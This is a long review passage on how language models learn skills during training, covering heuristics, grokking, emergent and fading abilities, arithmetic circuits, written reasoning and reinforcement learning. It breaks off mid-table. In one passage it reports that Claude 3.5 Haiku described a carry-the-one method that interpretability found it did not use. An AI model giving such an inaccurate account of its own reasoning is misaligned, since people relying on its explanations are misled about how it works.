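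Larger models moved further away from short n-grams than smaller ones. They began to beat the smaller models on standard benchmarks only in the last phase, after the fit to the heuristics had declined. This is roughly consistent with the claim, which predicts that models learn crude rules first and gain useful abilities once they have moved past them.

The heuristics don't disappear, though. Late in training, models still assign common words higher probabilities than 5-gram counts would suggest. Michaelov and colleagues also cite work that found Transformer circuits for two-word sequences that persist throughout training but become less effective. So training seems to add better methods more than it replaces the old ones.

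The percentages describe the model's behaviour and do not show how much of its mechanism relies on n-gram counts. Even a perfect predictor would often agree with 5-gram counts, because the counts are good evidence of what comes next. The study also did not test robustness, since it used ordinary sentences and did not vary them.

### Does generalization lag behind memorization?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer contains many small subnetworks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry.

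They counted a passage of training text as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss was low and hardly changed any more:

$$\ell_i(t) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell_i(t)-\ell_i(T)| \le 0.05,$$

where $\ell_i(t)$ is the average loss per token on passage $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the last checkpoint. They chose the threshold $\varepsilon$ separately for each domain, so that 20–25% of the passages would count as memorized before the end of training.

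Raw pretrained models are bad at following instructions, so Li and colleagues briefly trained every checkpoint further before giving it the test questions. They counted a question as solved once the answers stayed correct, with at most one later error. Then they grouped both the passages and the questions by when they had settled, and paired the groups so that the content of each pair was as similar as possible.

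Li and colleagues show four pairs of mathematics questions and matching passages. In each pair, accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer when the loss had levelled off later. They call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different material.

But low loss is a poor sign of memorization here. Unlike the tests on modular addition, the definition for OLMoE doesn't include a comparison with unseen examples. A passage can meet the definition before the model has trained on it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization. The thresholds are also far too lenient to identify text that the model can reproduce verbatim. In a check on the chemistry data, Li and colleagues varied the threshold $\varepsilon$ between 1.5 and 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means that the model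 gives the correct token a typical probability of about $e^{-2} \approx 14\%$, so its chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly would be practically zero.

Sorting the samples by when they settle could alone produce some of the delay. Suppose passages and questions each settled independently at a random one of the ten checkpoints. For passages that settled at the second checkpoint, the questions would then settle, on average, between the fifth and the sixth. Li and colleagues focus on the groups of passages that settled early, because these leave more checkpoints to study afterwards. They also keep mainly questions that the model answers consistently by the end, so the accuracy curves have to rise at some point. Chance alone would not explain why passages that settled later had longer delays, but difficulty might. Hard passages could settle late and hard questions later still, without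 one causing the other.

Li and colleagues found that the routing inside a model kept changing after the loss had levelled off. For each passage, they listed the experts that contributed most in each layer and joined the lists into a "pathway". They compared two pathways by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Early in training, nearly all passages had the same pathway. The pathways then diverged, and after the loss had stabilized, those of passages in the same domain became more similar again. This happened mostly in the early layers, while pathways in the last layer became more varied. The similarity between mathematics and code pathways showed no steady trend, so the change within domains is unlikely to be a general drift in how the router works.

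The distance between pathways correlated strongly with test accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 in the four domains. Training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently. But these correlations rest on at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun to rise steadily, and any two quantities that drift in one direction over such a period will correlate strongly. The pathways show that the model continues to reorganize while its loss on a passage is flat, as the modular addition network did, but they don't establish that it is moving from memorization to a rule.

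### A cleaner comparison using grammar

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticize the OLMoE study for defining grokking without held-out data and for its additional training, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. They devised a grammar-based substitute for held-out data.

Their test pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues identified the phrase that determines which sentence is correct (here "this sketch" or "this sketches") and searched for it in the model's training text. If either version appeared there word for word, they called the pair exposed.

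The models had 35, 60 and 130 million weights and were trained for 2,000 steps. In the 60-million-weight models, accuracy on exposed pairs usually reached 80% about 100 to 900 steps before accuracy on unexposed pairs did. Reshuffling the pairs 1,000 times into random groups of the same sizes showed how long a delay could arise by chance. For five of the six kinds of grammatical contrast, the real delay was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two runs. The sixth kind showed no delay.

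This is better evidence that models learn familiar phrases first, but it doesn't show memorization, because the training data may have contained thousands of other phrases that follow the same grammatical rule. The six contrasts were also selected from 67, most of which the models learned too early or too late to be useful for the test. The random groups match the real ones in size but not in word frequency. A pair counts as exposed even if the phrase first appears near the end of the 2,000 steps, long after the model has started to get it right. So the delay could partly reflect models learning common words before rare ones, the same gradual process that Michaelov and colleagues describe.

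A model can also have information about grammar that it doesn't yet use. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies this in Pythia models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from a network's internal values. It reports that at training step 512, probes could tell almost perfectly whether a verb agreed with its subject, while the models' own predictions were at or below chance. By the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, the predictions had improved on the simpler sentences. But in the model with 6.9 billion weights, a gap between the probes and the predictions remained until the end of training for sentences with a relative clause. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so this doesn't prove that the models had a complete grammar circuit that didn't yet control their output. But it does mean that failures in the output are an unreliable guide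 to what a network has learned.

### Networks that memorize and stay there, or generalize first

Memorization doesn't always lead to generalization, even after long training. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained Transformers on all additions and subtractions of single digits except the four that combine 5 and 7. Their largest network, with 10.6 million weights, got every sum in the training data right and none of the other four. They then trained a network of that size for 1.5 million steps, and it still failed all 40 attempts, ten at each of the missing sums. This was a single run with a learning rate one tenth of that in the main experiment, so it is weak evidence that the network could never have generalized.

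A network with 1,460 weights got all 40 attempts right. Barron and White think it was too small to memorize the sums and so had to find some structure in them. But it had not found much, since it scored 0% on additions with numbers up to 19. A slightly larger network, with 5,260 weights, got a few of the missing additions right early in training but soon got them wrong again.

Other networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found this order in image classifiers trained on real pictures, which it compared with classifiers trained on noise, where memorizing is the only way to succeed.

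Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured both stages in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Bonnaire and colleagues trained them on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces, and counted a generated face as memorized if the closest training photograph was less than a third as far from it as the second closest.

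The models needed about 100,000 steps to produce good new faces, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began much later, at a time proportional to the size of the training set:

$$t_{\text{memorize}} \approx 300\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs. With 1,024 photographs, that is about 300,000 steps, and with 8,192 it is about 2.5 million. In between, the model generalizes, and someone who stops training in time will never see it memorize. The explanation is that the smooth, broad features of the data are quicker to learn than the sharp details that distinguish one training image from another. Repetition alone can't account for the timing, because the same proportionality held when every step used the whole training set and the models had therefore processed each image equally often.

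The order is reversed in modular addition because the numbers are arbitrary symbols, so learning one sum doesn't obviously help the network with another, whereas faces resemble one another from the start. This fits the circuit-efficiency theory, which ties the delay to a general solution that is slow to learn. Language contains both kinds of material. Grammar appears in every sentence, but the capital of a small country has to be memorized, so a whole language model may not follow a single order.

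Lubana and colleagues found that a Transformer trained on an artificial language learned general structure before specific skills. The language had a grammar and rules about which things can have which properties (a telephone can't walk, for example), and nearly every training sentence was new. Once the Transformer had learned this structure, its performance on several narrower tasks suddenly improved at about the same time. Lubana and colleagues compare this to percolation, where a growing number of random links suddenly connects most of a network. Their percolation model predicts how the timing shifts when the structure of the data changes.

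### Skills that appear suddenly

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar jumps in real language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten different seeds for each size. The skills were elementary:

| Skill | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The numbers 1 to 9, then the same list again up to 8 | 9 |
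| In-context repetition | A text in which "atten" was followed by "tion", then "atten" again | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | A sentence in which John gives something to Mary, cut off before her name | "Mary" |

They counted a skill as having emerged if the correct token was the model's most likely prediction at the last checkpoint. They then searched the earlier checkpoints for the first correct prediction. On the copying prompt, some of the smaller models never acquired the skill, while all ten models did at both 160 and 410 million weights. Larger models acquired the skills earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. Zhao and colleagues had already found that the seed can determine whether a small model ends up with an ability. In the Pythia models, the seed also affected when the ability appeared.

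The probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because probability is a continuous measure, this result bears on the dispute over whether such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. However, the rise could have been spread over many training steps, since the checkpoints after step 512 are 1,000 steps apart and the model reads about two billion tokens between them.

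Average measures can hide these jumps. When Michaelov and colleagues trained models on the same text with different seeds and even different architectures, the models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onward. So two models can look almost identical across a hundred thousand ordinary words even if only one of them can copy a list.

#### Moving attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

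To copy a list, a model has to find where the current token occurred before and then look at what came next. Researchers have traced this ability to induction heads, attention heads that do the second step using the output of another head that connects each token to the one before it. An attention head gives every earlier position a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that position. The full set of weights for a prompt is the head's attention pattern.

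Baherwani and colleagues suspected that a model acquires a skill when its heads learn where to look. They tested this by patching, which means copying part of one network's computation into another:

1. They took the first checkpoint that solved the prompt and the one just before it.
2. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and saved the attention pattern of every head.
3. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replaced the pattern of one head with the saved one. The information that the head passed on still came from the earlier checkpoint.
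4. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token, leaving out heads that had merely shifted their attention to the first token.
5. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 highest-ranked heads together.

This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer heads had a smaller effect, so the skill depended on several heads at once. The earlier checkpoint apparently lacked mainly the right attention patterns.

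The result is less striking than it sounds, for two reasons. Baherwani and colleagues picked the 16 heads because they helped on this same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. The attention patterns also come from a model that can already produce the answer, and the patterns themselves can contain part of that answer. In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, one head put a lot of its attention on "John" before the skill emerged and nearly all of it on "Mary" afterwards.

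Experiments with artificial tasks support the same explanation without these problems, because the correct pattern is known in advance. In one task, a small Transformer received 16 random bits and had to predict output bits, each of which showed whether a fixed selection of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in abrupt drops. Baherwani and colleagues examined one drop closely and found that it occurred when two attention heads together picked out the right input bits for one output bit. When each selection contained eight bits, the network had learned almost nothing after 10,000 training steps, but with guidance toward the correct positions it learned the task in under 1,000. In another task, longer inputs also made the search harder, even though the rule stayed the same.

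Learning where to look differs from the brittle-to-robust process in the claim, because the network doesn't have to learn an unreliable version of the skill first. For a long time it has hardly any ability on the prompt, and then it has a fairly specific mechanism that works. The experiment doesn't rule out earlier heuristics, but they aren't necessary to explain the jump.

#### One prompt cannot show robustness

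Each result above is based on one prompt per skill. Baherwani and colleagues chose this design because models learned different prompts of the same task at different times, which blurred the trends. But a test of brittleness would need to measure that variation. A model that can copy one list but not yet another is brittle across inputs, yet it will appear to have the skill if it is tested only on the list it can copy.

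Even the finished models show signs of this. In a follow-up, Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on the ten models with 410 million weights. All ten had solved the original prompt, but only seven solved every prompt in the follow-up, and they analysed only those seven. In these models, the sets of 16 most important heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average. This is well above the 5% expected by chance, so the prompts share some machinery, but the overlap is far from complete. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the copying itself all at once but learn at different times to recognize the prompts that require it.

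The definition of emergence also doesn't require a model to succeed consistently over repeated attempts. The correct token only has to be more likely than any other single token. If it has a probability of 30% and no other token has more than 20%, the skill has emerged by this definition, but a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would still fail 70% of the time.

### Skills that fade

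In-context learning, which language models rely on heavily, is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can acquire this ability and later lose it. Researchers had previously assumed that it would persist.

Singh and colleagues gave small Transformers eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. During training, each character always had the same label, and the character to be labeled always appeared among the eight examples. The network could therefore succeed either by finding the matching example in the prompt (in-context learning) or by remembering the label in its weights. To find out which method it used, they sometimes tested it with labels assigned at random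 for each prompt. Remembered labels don't help on this test, so only in-context learning can beat guessing.

In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling, as the network slowly came to rely on what it had memorized instead. An earlier study with the same setup missed this because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million. Making the network deeper did not reliably slow the decline. Training on more kinds of characters did, and so did using a mixture of a few common characters and many rare ones, which is closer to how words are distributed in real text.

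Singh and colleagues call this "in a sense" the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent this shift, which fits the role of weight decay in the modular arithmetic experiments.

The later paper *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that the two methods compete but also help each other develop. In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the exact image that the network had to label. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the fading as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. A network starts with a simple strategy that generalizes, then switches to a more complex one tailored to its training tasks once it has seen enough data for the better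 predictions to outweigh the added complexity.

These experiments all use artificial data, but *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a small language model trained on ordinary web text. After "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she", even though "he" is more common in the text as a whole. By step 925, the model preferred "she" in 94% of such test sentences, including ones with new names. By step 3,500, it almost always preferred "he". It still got sentences like "Tom cried because" right, and the reversal was not visible in the overall loss.

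The model had gone from a rule to a heuristic. Li and Sreedhar attribute the loss to the web text, which provides evidence for the rule much less often than it reinforces "he". The rule survived in all nine runs on simple children's stories, which contain many sentences that support it. When they changed every "she" after a girl's name in these stories to "he", the rule disappeared in all three runs. Adding supporting sentences to the web text did not bring the rule back, even at three times the density found in the stories. Of the 42 predictions that Li and Sreedhar registered in advance, 22 held, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored, so the details of their account are far from settled.

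The pronoun rule also appeared early in every public Pythia model tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Models with 410 million weights or more kept it, but the smaller ones later lost it, the smallest most completely. Larger models may therefore keep this rule, though they might still lose rules for which the evidence is even rarer.

Results like these make it harder to identify when a skill emerges. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that a model which solves a prompt at one checkpoint will solve it at all later ones, and this held for the prompts they used. But if a model learned the pronoun rule by step 925 and had lost it by the end of training, the skill would never have emerged under their definition.

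## Arithmetic in language models: heuristics that are never replaced

One language model learned a collection of arithmetic heuristics early in training and still relied on them at the end, unlike the small models that replaced the pronoun rule with a worse one. Later models became far more dependable at arithmetic, but largely by writing out intermediate steps or running a calculator program. This case supports the claim that heuristics come first, but contradicts the claim that models become reliable by replacing them with a better mechanism, at least inside the network.

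### Locating the arithmetic circuit

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of them specially trained for arithmetic. A single token in these models can hold several digits, such as 226, and the study used only problems whose answer is also a single token. The model must therefore produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps.

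They found the relevant parts by activation patching, this time between two problems given to the same model and not between two checkpoints:

1. Run the model on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158.
2. Run it on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and save the output of every component.
3. Run the first problem again, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved one.
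4. Measure how far the model's prediction has moved from 158 toward 38.

The measure of this shift is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1,$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer before the replacement and $q$ its probability afterwards. A component that has nothing to do with the calculation leaves both probabilities alone, so both fractions equal 1 and $E$ is zero.

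In Llama3-8B, only six attention heads mattered for each of addition, subtraction and division, and only 20 for multiplication. The most important ones copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where layers of neurons in the second half of the network turn them into an answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of each layer's neurons) were enough, or 3,200 in total for each of the four operations.

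### 226 − 68 as a sum of weak rules

To find out what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues recorded how active each one was for every pair of numbers up to 300. Many neurons followed simple patterns. Some were active when a number fell within a certain range, others when it contained a certain digit or left a certain remainder when divided by a particular number.

They then matched neurons to heuristics automatically. If a heuristic applies to, say, 5,000 problems, they took the 5,000 problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many appeared in both sets. For neurons that directly favour certain answers, they also considered how much the neuron raised the score of the correct one. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and one neuron could match several heuristics. They classified 91% of the important neurons this way.

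One neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. A rough estimate of the difference between the two numbers is enough to activate it. Other neurons are active when the first number is even, which helps later layers but doesn't select an answer by itself. The table combines the rule from layer 24 with two invented rules of the same general kinds and compares four possible answers to 226 − 68.

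| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer lies between 150 and 180 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer ends in 8 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Answer leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| Rules in favour | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

None of these rules can solve the problem alone, but 158 gets the most support. The real model adds up contributions of different sizes from many more neurons.

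Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy, from 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because several heuristics support each answer. When they switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a particular problem, accuracy dropped much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from irrelevant heuristics.

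They also looked at why the model makes mistakes. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a lack of matching heuristics doesn't explain the errors. Together, those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less, either because some were inactive when they should have been active or because their effect was too weak. A model can therefore be brittle across inputs, getting a problem wrong even when many of its heuristics apply.

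### No takeover during training

Nikankin and colleagues then followed Pythia-6.9B through its published checkpoints, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Later checkpoints contained more of the final model's heuristic neurons. On average, the heuristic neurons that a checkpoint shared with the final model accounted for 79% of what all the checkpoint's heuristics contributed to performance.

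At every checkpoint, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off random neurons from the same circuit did much less damage. If an unrelated mechanism had produced the answers early in training, or had taken over later, some accuracy should have remained at those checkpoints. In modular addition, a general circuit replaces memorization, but in Pythia-6.9B the collection of heuristics grows and stabilizes without being replaced.

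The analysis can't cover training before step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which the model was good enough at arithmetic to study. The model may have memorized individual sums before then.

"Good enough" also overstates how well the finished Pythia-6.9B does arithmetic. With numbers up to 300, it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and the experiments use only problems that it answers correctly. Its training ended while it was still brittle, so we can't tell from its checkpoints whether more training would have produced a better mechanism. Llama3-8B is stronger evidence on this point, because it gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right and Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of heuristics in it. Evidently, a "bag of heuristics", as they call it, can be quite dependable within a limited range if the heuristics are good. But they did not follow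 Llama3-8B through training.

Multi-digit tokens also make ordinary column addition awkward, because the model receives 226 as one symbol rather than as 2, 2 and 6. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether periodic number features develop. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

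### Is a bag of heuristics the opposite of an algorithm?

Other researchers have examined some of the same models and found what looks like a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' internal values for a number $a$ closely fit a combination of

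$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each $T$ works like a dial that returns to its starting point after $T$ steps. The $T=10$ dial gives the number's last digit, the $T=2$ dial shows whether it is odd or even, and the plain $a$ gives its overall size. Together these form a kind of helix. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum, much as the modular addition network turns its dials.

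They also tested this by patching. In GPT-J, inserting the values predicted by the helix formula raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real internal values. A polynomial formula with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. But on some other tasks, such as division, the helix formula worked less well than a generic approximation of the same size.

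A perfectly executed algorithm of this kind would get every sum right, but Pythia-6.9B got 77% right in this range. That is well above the 30% that Nikankin and colleagues measured with numbers up to 300. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the model's ability depends a lot on the size of the numbers.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds numbers using a mixture of rough and exact rules. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path uses a stored table of one-digit sums to determine that the last digit is 5, since 6 + 9 = 15. The model combines the two results to get 95.

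This works because consecutive numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. If the last digit is right and the rough path's estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number with that digit must be the correct sum. Here the estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The procedure is therefore an algorithm rather than just a collection of guesses, though it depends on the rough path being accurate enough.

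When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths behind its answer, but no step that carried the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. So a model's description of a general method is poor evidence that it used one.

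The one-digit table is still more general than a list of memorized sums. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9, and adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. However, their tracing method relies on a simplified substitute for the network, and it gave them satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

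Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 as for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. These neurons form groups, each responsible for one period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company behind the research, gives the small sums for 6 + 8:

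| Period | Sum that the group computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 4 |

All three results agree with 14, but also with 4 and 24, so the model also needs information about the size of the sum. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the dials to ten times their normal size to steer the answer by changing them. They concede that these features alone may not fully control the later layers.

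On month questions, a model can also add correctly and still give the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B often fails on questions like "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result from these failures into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

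So heuristics and algorithms aren't clear opposites here. A neuron that is active for sums with a certain remainder looks like a heuristic until it is studied with its neighbours, when it looks like part of a dial. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, which it describes as compatible with heuristics but "far more organized" than earlier work suggested. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The rules probably fit together better than the word "bag" suggests, but nobody has shown that these models have a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

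None of this shows heuristics being replaced during training either, because the studies that found more structure looked at finished models. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), which trained Llama-3.1-8B further on month questions. Before that training, the model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of questions overall. Further training refined the old mechanism by sharpening the dials the model already had for periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

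Models also seem to use the same heuristics for different formats of a problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models. When a model solved an addition or subtraction in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures. They conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the copied activity came from an attempt where the model had already worked out the answer, so the high repair rate is weak evidence of why the other attempt failed.

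### Writing out the steps

Long multiplication is where a single pass through the network breaks down most clearly. Multiplying two numbers with $n$ digits each by the school method takes $n^2$ one-digit products, plus all the additions, yet a model has the same number of layers for every problem. If it writes out its steps, it gets a fresh pass for each token and can look back at earlier results in the text. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses small cases such as

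$$7 \times 26 = 7\times 20 + 7\times 6 = 140 + 42 = 182,$$

and argues that the memory needed for longer multiplications grows quadratically with the number of digits without written steps, but stays about constant with them.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, measured the difference on 500 multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. An answer counted only if its first 15 significant digits were all correct. The table compares the models' results with little or no written reasoning and with a large reasoning allowance.

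| Model | Correct, little or no reasoning | Correct, long reasoning | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 21 → 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 12 → 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 101 → 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 22 → 13,698 |

GPT-5 was the best of these models with long reasoning but among the worst without it, so being better at multiplying in one pass can't explain its success. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the commercial ones complied, so they treat those results as upper limits. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee success, as both Gemini models still got most problems wrong.

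*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example of a model using a correct written method and still getting the wrong answer. Asked for 62 × 79, the model Qwen3-8B correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), it got the sum right. Long multiplication works for any two numbers, but the model still has to do each small calculation internally.

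Training can also make a model regularly use steps that it had rarely produced before. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplications, only some of which included the working. When 10% or 25% of the examples included it, accuracy stayed near zero throughout pretraining and then rose to 100% during reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the models usually gave short answers without the working, so the ability would have seemed entirely new to someone who looked only at those answers.

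Kreitner and colleagues try to get language models to do arithmetic without written reasoning or tools, which they call "crutches". They encode each number as a single token that contains its binary form, and report that even small models can then learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly. This suggests that models need long reasoning partly because of how numbers are usually encoded.

### Calling a calculator

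Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell clearly as the numbers got longer for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short Python program. Most of the other models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and over 87% of those made by Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 10. These carrying errors occurred roughly independently, so they accumulate over a long sum as small errors per step do over a long task.

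GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokens hold up to three digits. Making long numbers one digit longer could therefore make them easier to add. The models had become reliable on short sums but were still brittle when the length changed.

Running a program removes the cause of these errors, since the interpreter's addition is exact. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a guarantee obtained by moving the work outside the model instead of improving the model. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

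### Did anything change inside?

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for internal changes in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training after pretraining. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally from reinforcement learning. Dalton compared checkpoints from these stages on two- to six-digit addition.

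Probes could read the carried digits from the model's internal values about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but the model's written steps improved. Dalton gave each of the three versions of the model the steps written by the others and asked for a final answer. All three were more accurate with the final version's steps, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. Training had apparently made the model better at writing useful steps but not at using them.

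This is the most direct evidence that arithmetic can become more dependable without a new internal mechanism, but it is far from conclusive. Only the final version gained significantly from writing out its steps (6.2 percentage points), and its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. The comparison also excludes unfinished responses, which were common when the final version added six-digit numbers. When Dalton tried to change a carried digit inside the network, the answer rarely changed as predicted. The probes may therefore be detecting information that the model doesn't use, so the real mechanism could have changed without the probes showing it.

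One could also argue that a replacement did take place, but outside the weights. A model that writes out a long multiplication is following a general algorithm, using the text as memory and its internal rules for the small steps. These written steps come before the answer and affect it, unlike the explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave after answering. The full procedure is more reliable than the brittle internal rules, though it still depends on them at every line.

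## Reinforcement learning: turning rare successes into regular ones

In the multiplication experiments, reinforcement learning took models from near-zero accuracy to 100% by getting them to write out steps they had previously written only occasionally. Developers use this kind of training mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It makes unreliable abilities reliable, sometimes quickly, as expected from how the method works. But there is little evidence that it does so by replacing an old mechanism with a new one.

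### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

The full name of the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a widely used version, a training step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, picking its words partly at random.
2. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The answer gets a reward $r$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
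3. The training software compares each reward with the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

4. It then shifts the weights so that answers with a positive $A$ become more probable and answers with a negative $A$ less probable.

The next group comes from the updated model. Only the final result counts, so nobody has to show the model how to reach it.

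If one of eight answers is right, it gets an $A$ of about +2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every $A$ is zero, and the problem doesn't change the weights at all. How often a group contains something to reinforce depends on the model's success rate:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Groups of 32 with at least one success |
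|---|---|---|
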